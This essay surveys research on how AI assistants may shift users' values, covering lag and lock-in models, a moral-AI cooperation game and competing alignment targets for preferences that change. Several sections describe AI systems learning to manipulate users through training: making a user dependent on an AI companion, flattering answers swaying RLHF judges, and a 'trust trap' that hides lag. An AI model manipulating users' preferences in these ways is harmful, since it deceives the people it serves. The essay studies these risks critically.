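Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled situations of this kind at Google DeepMind. Write *V* for the user's values, *E* for the values that would best suit present conditions (the "environment"), and *M* for the assistant's stored picture of the user's values. In the simplest version, these change at each step as follows:

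change in *V* = *α* × (*M* − *V*) + *w* × (*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ* × (*V* − *M*).

Here *w* is how fast the user learns from the environment, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture, and *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the user. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant more if it consistently acts on their values. In the equations, *α* measures only influence, so "AI influence" is a clearer name.

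Suppose the environment moves at a steady speed *v*. After a while, *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant's picture has to be *v*/*λ* behind the user to keep pace, so it pulls the user back by *α* × *v*/*λ* at every step. To keep moving despite that pull, the user must be far enough behind the environment for *w* × lag to equal *v* + *α* × *v*/*λ*. This gives

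lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*) × *v*.

With the paper's default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the lag is 40 × 0.002, or 0.08, compared with 0.04 when the AI has no influence. If the assistant learned five times as fast (*λ* = 0.5), the lag would be 0.048. These figures illustrate the case of a single user. The paper's simulations normally have 1,000 users who also influence one another, and an environment that moves at random instead of in a straight line.

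A lag of 0.08 puts the user 40 steps behind the environment, compared with 20 steps without AI influence. A step has no fixed length, so these delays can't be converted into months or years. The user's values still change as fast as the environment does, only later. They would fall further and further behind only if the assistant stopped learning altogether (*λ* = 0). The user would then move at *w*/(*w* + *α*) of the environment's speed, which is a third at the default settings. That is the closest the basic model comes to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change, whether or not it deserves to last.

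Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady change, more AI influence always leaves people worse off. They score how well a person does, including on tasks the assistant does for them, using a scale where 1 is a perfect fit with the environment. The harm is small at the default settings, where AI influence lowers a single user's score from about 0.993 to 0.980.

Users may not notice that they are falling behind, because they judge the assistant by how well it matches them. The distance between *V* and *M* is *v*/*λ*, or 0.02, however strong the AI's influence is. By the paper's formula, people would rely on such an assistant more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

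### Sudden shocks

A technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis can also change the environment abruptly. When Tomašev and colleagues made the simulated environment jump by 0.8, the simulated people took longer to regain 90% of their earlier score when AI influence was stronger. Recovery times rose sharply where AI influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1.

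In another simulation, the environment jumped by 1.5. A population with an AI influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with an influence of 0.5 remained badly matched to the environment for the remaining 120 or so steps and kept using its assistants.

A longer run would probably have shown the second population recovering, although Tomašev and colleagues describe it as trapped. They prove in their appendix that the gap left by any shock eventually shrinks to nothing if the environment then stays still. For a single user with the default learning rates, 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps with an AI influence of 0.5, compared with 6% for an influence of 0.1. At an influence of 0.5, the remaining gap would then halve about every 89 steps, and people might still suffer a great deal in the meantime.

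### What the equations assume

The model equates good values with values that fit the environment. If a government starts persecuting a minority, *E* moves, and people who go on defending the minority count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a pull towards the past could protect people from some harmful changes. The lag therefore measures how far people's values are behind the environment, but not whether those values should change to fit it.

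In the basic model, AI can pull people only towards their own past values. Real chatbots can push people in other directions. Teng and colleagues found that their chatbot could make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), people's preferences move towards the average of what the AI produces. This could make a population more alike, whereas an assistant that pulls each user towards their own past values helps to preserve differences.

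In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which a company builds its own fixed values into every assistant. Suppose one group's conditions suit a value of +1, another's suit −1, and the company prefers 0. If the assistants give the company's values as much weight as the user's, and the other settings stay at their defaults, the groups' values end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if the groups never meet.

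The simulations also keep the same people throughout, so they leave out cohort replacement. Young people have few old values for an assistant to remember, so a real society might catch up sooner than the simulated one, with the young changing first.

### If AI also changes the environment

The basic model's most serious omission for forecasting social change is that AI doesn't affect the environment. The man in the example needed a new view of work because AI had taken over the jobs, but the equations treat that change as if something other than AI caused it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sketch a more general framework in which an AI's actions can change the outside world as well as a person's beliefs and preferences.

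If AI doubled the speed of environmental change in the DeepMind model from 0.002 to 0.004, the user would still be 40 steps behind, but twice as much would change in those steps, so the lag would double from 0.08 to 0.16. Tomašev and colleagues don't make this calculation, and the doubled speed is an invented figure.

Even an AI that didn't influence anyone's values would raise the lag from 0.04 to 0.08 if it doubled the speed of change. Faster-learning assistants couldn't bring the lag below 0.08, because that part of it comes from people's own learning. But AI might help people understand new conditions. If it doubled *w* as well as *v*, the lag would return to 0.08 with the default AI influence.

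Tomašev and colleagues consider the opposite effect on learning, in which people see the world partly through their assistants. If half of what a user learns about the environment really reflects the assistant's picture of that user, the lag rises to 0.18 at the original speed of change.

In another version of the model, institutions gradually adjust to public opinion, so people's values do affect the environment. AI can then slow social change by holding opinion back, but it still can't speed it up. If institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, the environment moves at half its original speed without AI influence. With the default influence, it moves at a third of its original speed, and the lag is only about 0.027. A small lag can therefore mean either that people are adapting well or that society has slowed down.

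### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between one AI system and its many users. Users tell the AI what they think, and its developer trains the next version partly on what they say. The new version repeats those views to users, who take this as independent confirmation and become more confident. The following version is then trained on their more confident statements.

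Qiu and colleagues imagined a group of people estimating an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors but are right on average, and tells an AI their overall estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result. Nobody realises that the announcement includes their own earlier estimate, so they count the same evidence again and again.

Let *n* be the number of users, *a* the AI's trust in each user, and *b* each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and a lower number means discounting it. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. With 100 users and a trust of 0.05 in each direction, the multiplier is 0.25, so repeated evidence counts for less on each trip and everyone eventually arrives at the truth.

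If trust is 0.11 in each direction, the multiplier is 1.21, and each echo carries more weight than the last. The errors in the earliest measurements then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the multiplier is at most 1, and almost surely never does if it is higher. This lock-in is more than a delay, because new evidence counts for less and less.

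Qiu and colleagues consider the condition fairly weak, since with 100 users, trust in each direction needs to be only just over 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up the certainty of all its users. If it gives all of them together the weight of one person, *a* is 1/*n* and the multiplier is *b*. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. They note that people usually give each member of a large group less weight. Fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would also work against lock-in.

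The theorem concerns questions whose true answer people could find by measuring. Whether divorce is acceptable may not be such a question. A feedback loop could still make people agree about divorce and feel more certain of their view, but the theorem wouldn't show that they were wrong.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people discussing four subjects, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people consulted an authority without knowing that it got its opinions from the group. On every subject, their opinions ended up close together near one extreme. The same small language model played every person and the authority, so its biases may explain part of the agreement.

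### Evidence from chat records

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a free website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each update, because the new version has learned from more recent human data.

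Overall, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The updates gave more support to the hypothesis, since the trend on the main measure turned downwards at all three updates with enough data. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them. Variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant.

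Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Updates change a chatbot in many ways, so a drop after one doesn't show that the cause was the chatbot repeating users' opinions back to them. The study also measured the topics people wrote about, not their beliefs. Someone could ask about abortion every day without changing their mind, and a group that discussed only abortion could still disagree completely about it.

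Changes in the mix of users may explain some of the trends. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. Most of the change in overall use came from new users who behaved differently from the start. They also found that WildChat contains far too many highly proficient users to represent the public. New users could easily produce a gradual trend, but they are less likely to explain a change that begins on the day of an update, or changes within the same person.

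People may also react to an unfamiliar model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled into habits of phrasing within a few conversations, then began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That switch was a bigger change than the updates Qiu studied, and it affected users' wording, not their subject matter. But the finding suggests that a new model can change how people write to it even if the model has learned nothing from them.

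### Moral AI and its customers

AI could also change a population's values without changing anyone's mind, by making some kinds of people more successful than others. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines this possibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper's worked example, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

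Some people in the model are selfish and care only about their earnings. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 points when both sides cooperate. They want to cooperate if their partner will, but they can't tell which strangers are selfish. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population.

Ao and Wu then introduce a "moral AI", which acts for its user and cannot defect. Everyone can see who is using it, so a conditional cooperator who meets a user can safely cooperate. Whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a sixth of the population, some of them adopt it. When their share is between a sixth and a half, moral AI therefore produces cooperation that wouldn't otherwise happen.

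Selfish people never adopt the moral AI, and they defect against anyone who does. If 30% of people are conditional cooperators, about 53% of them adopt it. Selfish people then earn 1.64 on average, and conditional cooperators earn 1.10. Without the moral AI, everybody would defect and earn 1, so both groups gain, but the selfish gain more. The people who use the moral AI earn only 0.9, but the satisfaction of cooperating makes up for the loss.

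Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common, which might happen if people imitate success. The share of conditional cooperators falls from 30% towards about 17%, and demand for the moral AI disappears. Everyone then defects and earns the same, so the share of conditional cooperators doesn't recover. If nobody had invented the moral AI, it would have stayed at 30%.

Imperfections in the moral AI change where the decline stops. If people can identify a stranger's AI only 80% of the time, adopting the moral AI is less worthwhile, and the decline stops at about 21%. If the rule against defecting fails 10% of the time, the decline continues to about 15.5%, because users can occasionally defect, which keeps the moral AI attractive for longer.

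Letting people refuse to deal with others makes a bigger difference. If everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't, selfish people have to adopt it too, and everyone earns 3. The model also permits outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage, and it doesn't determine which outcome a society would reach. Many real markets let people choose whom to deal with, so erosion is less certain there than in the basic model.

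Experiments give mixed support to the idea that people exploit a partner who is sure to cooperate. In Anwar and Georgalos (2026), *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played repeated games against a chatbot. A chat before each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and people then tended to cooperate with the AI unconditionally. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people defected in roughly 10–20% of cases when they expected their partner to cooperate. But in an evolutionary simulation in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a population became less cooperative when machines were cooperative enough.

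These experiments don't exactly match Ao and Wu's model. People who play repeatedly can punish a defector, but the strangers in the model meet only once. A person may also treat a chatbot differently from an AI that represents another person.

### Data that could tell the models apart

The models concern different uses of AI, so all of them could be right at once.

| Model | What the AI does | Predicted effect on values | What would reduce the effect |
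|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Pulls each user towards their own past | People change later | Assistants that update faster |
| Qiu and colleagues | Repeats users' views as if they were independent evidence | People converge and become more confident | Less trust, or more independent evidence |
| Ao and Wu | Commits its users to cooperate | Cooperative people become rarer | A right to refuse selfish partners |

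Researchers could adapt an existing trial to test the DeepMind model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that knew their survey answers, or one with no personal information. Participants asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The researchers measured outcomes such as closeness to the AI and willingness to share information, but not whether participants' values changed.

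A longer version could survey participants about their values every month, preferably while many people are changing their views. If Tomašev and colleagues are right, people whose assistants remember them should change their values later than people whose assistants don't, especially if the memory updates slowly. The lock-in hypothesis implies that people's values will converge even with memory turned off, because they all use the same underlying model.

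A company could test the feedback loop directly by training two versions of a chatbot, only one of which learns from recent conversations with users, and randomly assigning people to use one or the other. Qiu and colleagues' argument implies that people using the version trained on conversations should become more alike in their opinions and more confident in them. Researchers would need to measure those opinions directly, because the variety of subjects people chat about is a poor measure of how much their opinions vary.

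Testing Ao and Wu's model would require data from a marketplace where AI agents make deals for people. Researchers could measure how cooperative sellers were beforehand, then record which sellers chose an agent with binding rules and how much each seller earned. The model predicts that sellers who accept binding rules will earn less than selfish ones, and that cooperative sellers will become rarer. Falling demand for agents with binding rules would be weak evidence on its own, because those agents might be expensive or bad at bargaining. If some sellers could refuse partners without binding rules, the decline in cooperative sellers might stop.

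Researchers can also use chat records to estimate how strongly people and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-way model to 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people, many of whom had developed delusions while using chatbots. This model fitted the data better than one in which the chatbots didn't influence the people. The people's immediate effect on the chatbots was stronger, but the chatbots' effect on the people faded more slowly. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones, which the DeepMind model leaves out.

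Those 19 people are far from typical, and the analysis can't prove what caused their beliefs. But applying a similar method to ordinary users and their values could produce estimates to replace some of the numbers that modellers now have to choose, such as the default AI influence of 0.1 in the DeepMind model. If the true figure were 0.01, the lag in the single-user example would be 0.044, slightly more than the 0.04 expected with no AI influence.

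## Which preferences AI should serve when it changes them

Even if researchers knew exactly how strongly an AI system influences its users, someone would still have to decide which influence is acceptable. The answer depends on the system's alignment target, meaning what its developers want it to serve. The target could be what users want now, what they would want after careful thought, or what is good for them whether or not they want it.

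Most ways of training AI rely on the static-preference assumption, that the people a system serves will keep their current preferences. This assumption does little harm if the system sorts photographs, but it can do a lot if the system can change what people want.

### Making people easier to satisfy

Suppose Daniel spends most evenings with friends and rates each year of this life at 5 units. An AI system could get him to spend his evenings with an AI companion instead. He would get nothing out of the first year, when he would be losing touch with his friends but not yet attached to the companion. After that, his preferences would have changed. Under his old and new preferences, he would rate his possible lives as follows.

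| | A year with friends | A year with the companion, after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 5 | −2 |
| New preferences | 1 | 9 |

If the system leaves Daniel alone, ten years are worth 5 × 10 = 50 units to him. If it changes him, they are worth 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 by the preferences he has at the time, but 9 × −2 = −18 by his old preferences.

A developer might assume Daniel's preferences are fixed and train the system to maximise his total satisfaction. The developer never asks the system to change Daniel, but training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and changing him raises it by 31 units. The system can learn to manipulate him without planning to, if it comes across behaviour that makes him easier to satisfy.

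*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, so an AI that serves many people could score better by making their preferences more alike.

### A model in which preferences can change

The standard mathematical description of an AI that makes a series of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

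Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed reward function with a family of them. Which one a person has depends on their "cognitive state" *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. An action *a* can now change both the world *s* and the person:

(*s*, *θ*) → (*s*′, *θ*′), with a probability that depends on *a*.

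The same event can therefore have two scores, as Daniel's evening with the companion does. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every set of preferences a person could come to have. In that case, the developer has to choose which preferences count, and that choice determines the alignment target.

Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition is clear enough for an assistant that can stay silent, but it is harder to apply to a news feed because a feed has to show something.

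How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Over two years, changing Daniel's preferences gives him 9 units and leaving him alone gives him 10. Over three years the figures are 18 and 15, so changing him gives the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If people are more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment will influence them, provided it plans far enough ahead.

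Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. A misleading headline gets a click immediately but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead would choose it, while one that looks further might not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

### Eight targets

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets. The table applies each to Daniel, assuming he would have kept his old preferences if the AI had left him alone.

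| Target | Preferences that count | Left alone | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has each year | 50 | 81 | Change him |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | 50 | 81 | Change him |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | 50 | −18 | Leave him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had each year without the AI | 50 | −18 | Leave him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has each year, but the AI may not alter them | 50 | Forbidden | Leave him |
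| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one year ahead | 5 | 0 | Leave him |
| Privileged reward | Whichever set the developer considers correct | 50 (old) or 10 (new) | −18 (old) or 81 (new) | Depends on the developer |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | 50 and 10 | −18 and 81, so forbidden | Leave him |

Real-time reward has the fault already described. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period come close to using it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

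Final reward is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives an AI even more freedom to manipulate them. Suppose Daniel's first year with the companion were miserable, at −40. An AI maximizing real-time reward would leave him alone, because −40 + 81 is only 41. An AI maximizing final reward could still change him, if his new self looked back and no longer minded that year. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots in which people compare finished answers. A flattering answer can sway the person judging it before they choose.

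Initial reward protects Daniel only if the developer measures his preferences before the change. If the developer measures them afterwards, the AI will try to keep him with the companion even if he starts to miss his friends, which is a form of value lock-in. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that served this ambition would push him into a life he would come to hate.

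Natural shifts reward allows for preference changes that would have happened without the AI. But it doesn't count improvements that happen only because of the AI, and an AI optimizing it would push the poet too.

Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on people's preferences. This also rules out most useful help, such as that of a language tutor or a good therapist, because it changes what people want. In all five of Carroll's main examples, the best action under this target is the default one, which usually means doing nothing.

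An AI with myopic reward leaves Daniel unchanged only because his first year with the companion is so bad. If that year were worth 6 units, the AI would change him even if every later year were terrible. Such an AI would also be bad at any task whose benefits take time to appear.

Privileged reward works well if the developer picks the right preferences. The difficulty is knowing which those are.

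ParetoUD is Carroll's own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning that a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD excludes any policy that is worse than another by some of those sets of preferences and no better by the rest. An AI that helped Daniel find a better club, worth 55 units by his old preferences and 12 by his new ones, would pass. Few choices are so uncontroversial, and in four of the five examples ParetoUD recommends the default action. In the other, it allows the AI to make a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks as much water as he originally wanted to.

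Carroll and colleagues conclude that every target either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. They assume the AI already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not solve the problem. Using the scores also requires assuming that units from different years can be added together and that Daniel's old and new units are comparable. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If the new Daniel just gives higher marks to everything he likes, the difference between 81 and 50 means very little.

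### When the change is moral learning

The same numbers could apply to a change that most people would welcome. Suppose Daniel keeps his teenage daughter out of school to run the house, as his father did with his sisters. He mentions this to an AI assistant, which gives him accurate information about what happens to girls who leave school early. He spends a year feeling guilty and arguing with relatives (0 units), then nine years watching his daughter do well (9 units a year). Those nine years score −2 by his old preferences, because the house is untidy and his relatives disapprove.

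Initial reward rules out this change as firmly as it rules out the companion. As a result, Daniel loses 31 units by the preferences he would have had at the time. By the values he would have come to hold, he loses 71, because ten more years of the old arrangement are worth only 10 by those values. The targets count only the user's preferences, so neither figure includes his daughter's loss, which is probably larger.

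Real-time reward gives the better answer here only because the numbers are higher, and it would also favor the companion for that reason. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples that have identical numbers. In one, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who is then glad to see more conspiracy theories. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to get off the couch and exercise, and she is then glad of the nudges. No formula that uses only these numbers can favor protecting Bob but nudging Diana.

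A developer could add more information to the model, such as whether the AI told the truth. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to capture everything morally relevant this way. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

Later work has mostly restated the problem or set limits on it, without finding a target that avoids both kinds of failure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the problem "performative target shift" and still lists it among the difficulties developers face.

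### Choosing for a future self

Philosophers had already studied a similar problem in everyday choices that change what people want. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses experiences, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire, that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul argues that people can't choose such an experience rationally by predicting how much they will enjoy it, because they don't yet know what it is like. They can instead decide whether they want to find out who they would become. On this view, an assistant should not present the 9 units a year as a reason for Daniel to take up with a companion, but it could ask whether he wants to discover that kind of life.

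Daniel could ask people who already have AI companions, but Paul replies that the experience has changed them too, just as every vampire may recommend becoming a vampire. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later applied this point to nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Sunstein had defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves", but this test stops working if the nudge changes the judgement. Paul's reply is strong when the only evidence is reported satisfaction, but weaker for the daughter's schooling, because Daniel can look at earnings and health as well as what other fathers say.

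Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), suggests that people take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves want. In a simple version, let *w* be the weight on Daniel's new preferences and 1 − *w* the weight on his old ones. Changing him is better if

−18 × (1 − *w*) + 81 × *w* > 50 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w*,

which is true when *w* is above about 0.49. This gives his new preferences a say even about the life in which he never acquires them. If they count only when he actually has them, staying with his friends is worth the full 50, and *w* has to be above about 0.69.

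An AI could easily exploit the weights. If each year's self counted equally, an AI that changed Daniel in the first year would give the new preferences nine of the ten votes. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set their weights, so he could reply that Daniel may give little weight to a self who shares few of his values. But a father who has changed his mind about educating girls may also share few values with his earlier self. Weights that protect Daniel from the companion could therefore also keep that father's daughter out of school.

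### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. "Coherent" means the AI should act where those improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues note that the idea can also apply to one person. They class it as a kind of privileged reward.

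This approach could distinguish Daniel's two cases, which the numbers in the table do not. If he knew more about girls' education, he would probably want his daughter in school, but if he knew more about AI companions, he might still prefer his friends.

Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a person into such an ideal state and ask what they want. Calculating the answer instead would mean separating people's real wishes from their mistakes, and no known method does this reliably. A defender could reply that an AI doesn't need the complete answer, because it could correct one factual error at a time and see whether the person's view changes.

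Extrapolating people's wishes helps less when they disagree about values instead of facts. A person's view on euthanasia, for example, might depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. Yudkowsky would answer that the AI should hold back where extrapolated wishes conflict, but then it would offer little help with many of the questions people care about most.

### Rules that go with a role

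Doctors have to follow standards on matters such as consent and honesty, rather than simply trying to maximise patients' satisfaction. Patients, lawyers and the profession have argued over these standards for years. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that AI systems should likewise follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone affected should help negotiate those norms.

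An assistant's role might require it to answer truthfully and avoid encouraging dependence. It could then tell Daniel about the effects of leaving school without having to add up his future satisfaction, and it would have a reason not to draw him away from his friends.

But norms can change too, and AI may help change them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the example of people gradually accepting more independent AI because they get used to dealing with it. Some roles have also had bad norms. In 1900, for example, a loyal servant might have helped a father keep his daughter at home.

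Supporters can reply that norms are at least public. Journalists, courts and professional bodies can argue about a proposed change before anyone builds it into an AI system, whereas Daniel's preferences could shift without anybody noticing. This makes role-based norms more practical than the other philosophical proposals, though their quality depends on the process that produces them.

### Limiting how preferences change

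Kanwal and Tran take a different approach in *Constructive Alignment*, which appeared online in July 2026. They argue that AI will inevitably affect what people want, and that developers should set limits on how it does so. Within those limits, the AI tries to improve the person's well-being. They propose five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Daniel might want to talk to the companion tonight but value friendship more.
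- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should approve of the whole course of events when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI should not move a person's preferences too far or too quickly from where they would otherwise have been.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, if those beliefs affect what they want.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

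Reflective endorsement uses a person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward. If Daniel grew attached to the companion, he would approve of the change, so the other limits would have to protect him.

Bounded influence is the most direct protection, but both of its formulas have problems. The first adds up, over time, the distance between the person's preferences and where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Daniel's old preferences are at 0 and his new ones at 1, a permanent shift of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total every year, which comes to 3 over ten years and 9 over thirty. An assistant that caused this shift could therefore exceed the limit eventually without influencing Daniel any further. Kanwal and Tran intend the second formula to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so a sudden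 shift of 0.3 and a gradual one would either both pass or both fail.

These problems could be fixed, but deciding how large the limits should be is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave that open. They also concede that comparison with no intervention works badly when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, since an AI may then need to intervene. That exception could help Daniel's daughter, but someone would have to decide that his view of girls' education counts as discrimination. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their own approach allows an AI to do more, but it depends more on somebody's moral judgement.

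They also argue that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A spell checker would need few of these limits, while a companion that remembers years of conversations would need most of them.

### Targets that follow people as they change

Another group of proposals allows the preferences and values that AI serves to change over time. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of such work, describes ProgressGym, a project that uses historical moral data to study how AI might keep up with moral progress. Other researchers want to judge an AI by how well it satisfies people over a whole sequence of events. The order of events can matter, as when someone wants dessert after the main course.

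An assistant that quickly updates to match a user's preferences would reduce the delay that Tomašev and colleagues found in their model. But it would also follow changes it had caused. Once Daniel preferred the companion, the assistant would try to satisfy that new preference.

Adaptive systems can also mistake random variation for a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

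On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were less stable when the choice was difficult. The researchers also trained simple models to predict each person's choices, and the models made more errors for people whose answers and ways of deciding had shifted.

Some participants considered fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or they might have been tired. An AI would need to know which before it updated its estimate of their preferences, and it couldn't tell from their choices alone. Kiley and Vaisey could separate lasting change from noise in the General Social Survey only because they had answers from years apart.

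### Changing institutions as well as models

A company may abandon a good target if another is more profitable. If it earns more when Daniel spends longer with his companion, it has a reason to choose a target that prolongs his use. Carroll and colleagues warn that such pressures could make undesirable influence more likely than their analysis suggests, because they assumed a developer who cared only about users' welfare.

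Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *Full-Stack Alignment* to align institutions as well as AI models. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary, the proposal would represent values as norms, roles and obligations instead of simple preferences, and keep them consistent from the software up to the organisation that runs it. A rule against encouraging dependence would then apply to a company's sales targets as well as its chatbot.

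Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what consistency should look like but gives no mechanism for producing it. Existing institutions offer some possible mechanisms, such as audits or a legal duty to act in the user's interest, but it is unclear who would enforce the rules and what would count as a violation.

### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Asking users isn't enough to decide which preferences AI should serve, because their answers can depend on when they are asked. Daniel would refuse both the companion and his daughter's schooling before either change, and approve of both afterwards. Requiring consent beforehand therefore blocks moral learning, but AI could manipulate users if their approval afterwards were enough.

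A better test is how the AI changed his mind. Giving him accurate information about schools is different from telling him that his friends don't really like him. Societies already regulate teachers, doctors and advertisers partly by limiting their methods, without fully deciding what people should end up wanting.

This test leaves many difficult cases unresolved. An AI could tell Daniel only true things and still mislead him by leaving out other relevant facts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

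The disagreement also affects how researchers measure harm. Sharma and colleagues counted a change in someone's moral judgement as harmful if it didn't reflect the person's "authentic values". Someone has to decide which values are authentic, and in that study Claude did, following the researchers' instructions.

The public could help set the rules, but people want different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Many also worried about bias, but some complained of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others of a "white male eurocentric" one. These respondents might all support a ban on biased influence but disagree in almost every case about whether the AI had broken it.

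Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggested in 2025 that AI should follow principles chosen by a fair process. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that this is more plausible than assuming one set of values is correct, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. That is difficult, but less so than it sounds, because people who disagree about abortion often accept the same courts and elections.

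When a company asks people how its chatbot should behave, the chatbot may already have influenced their answers if they have spent years talking to it. Older procedures didn't have to handle this problem. One precaution would be for consultations to include people who rarely use AI and compare their answers with everyone else's.

### What AI companies say about influencing users

For now, AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave. It allows Claude to try to change people's beliefs and actions by sharing evidence, giving good arguments, or appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. Claude may not offer bribes, exploit psychological weaknesses, or mislead people through selective emphasis.

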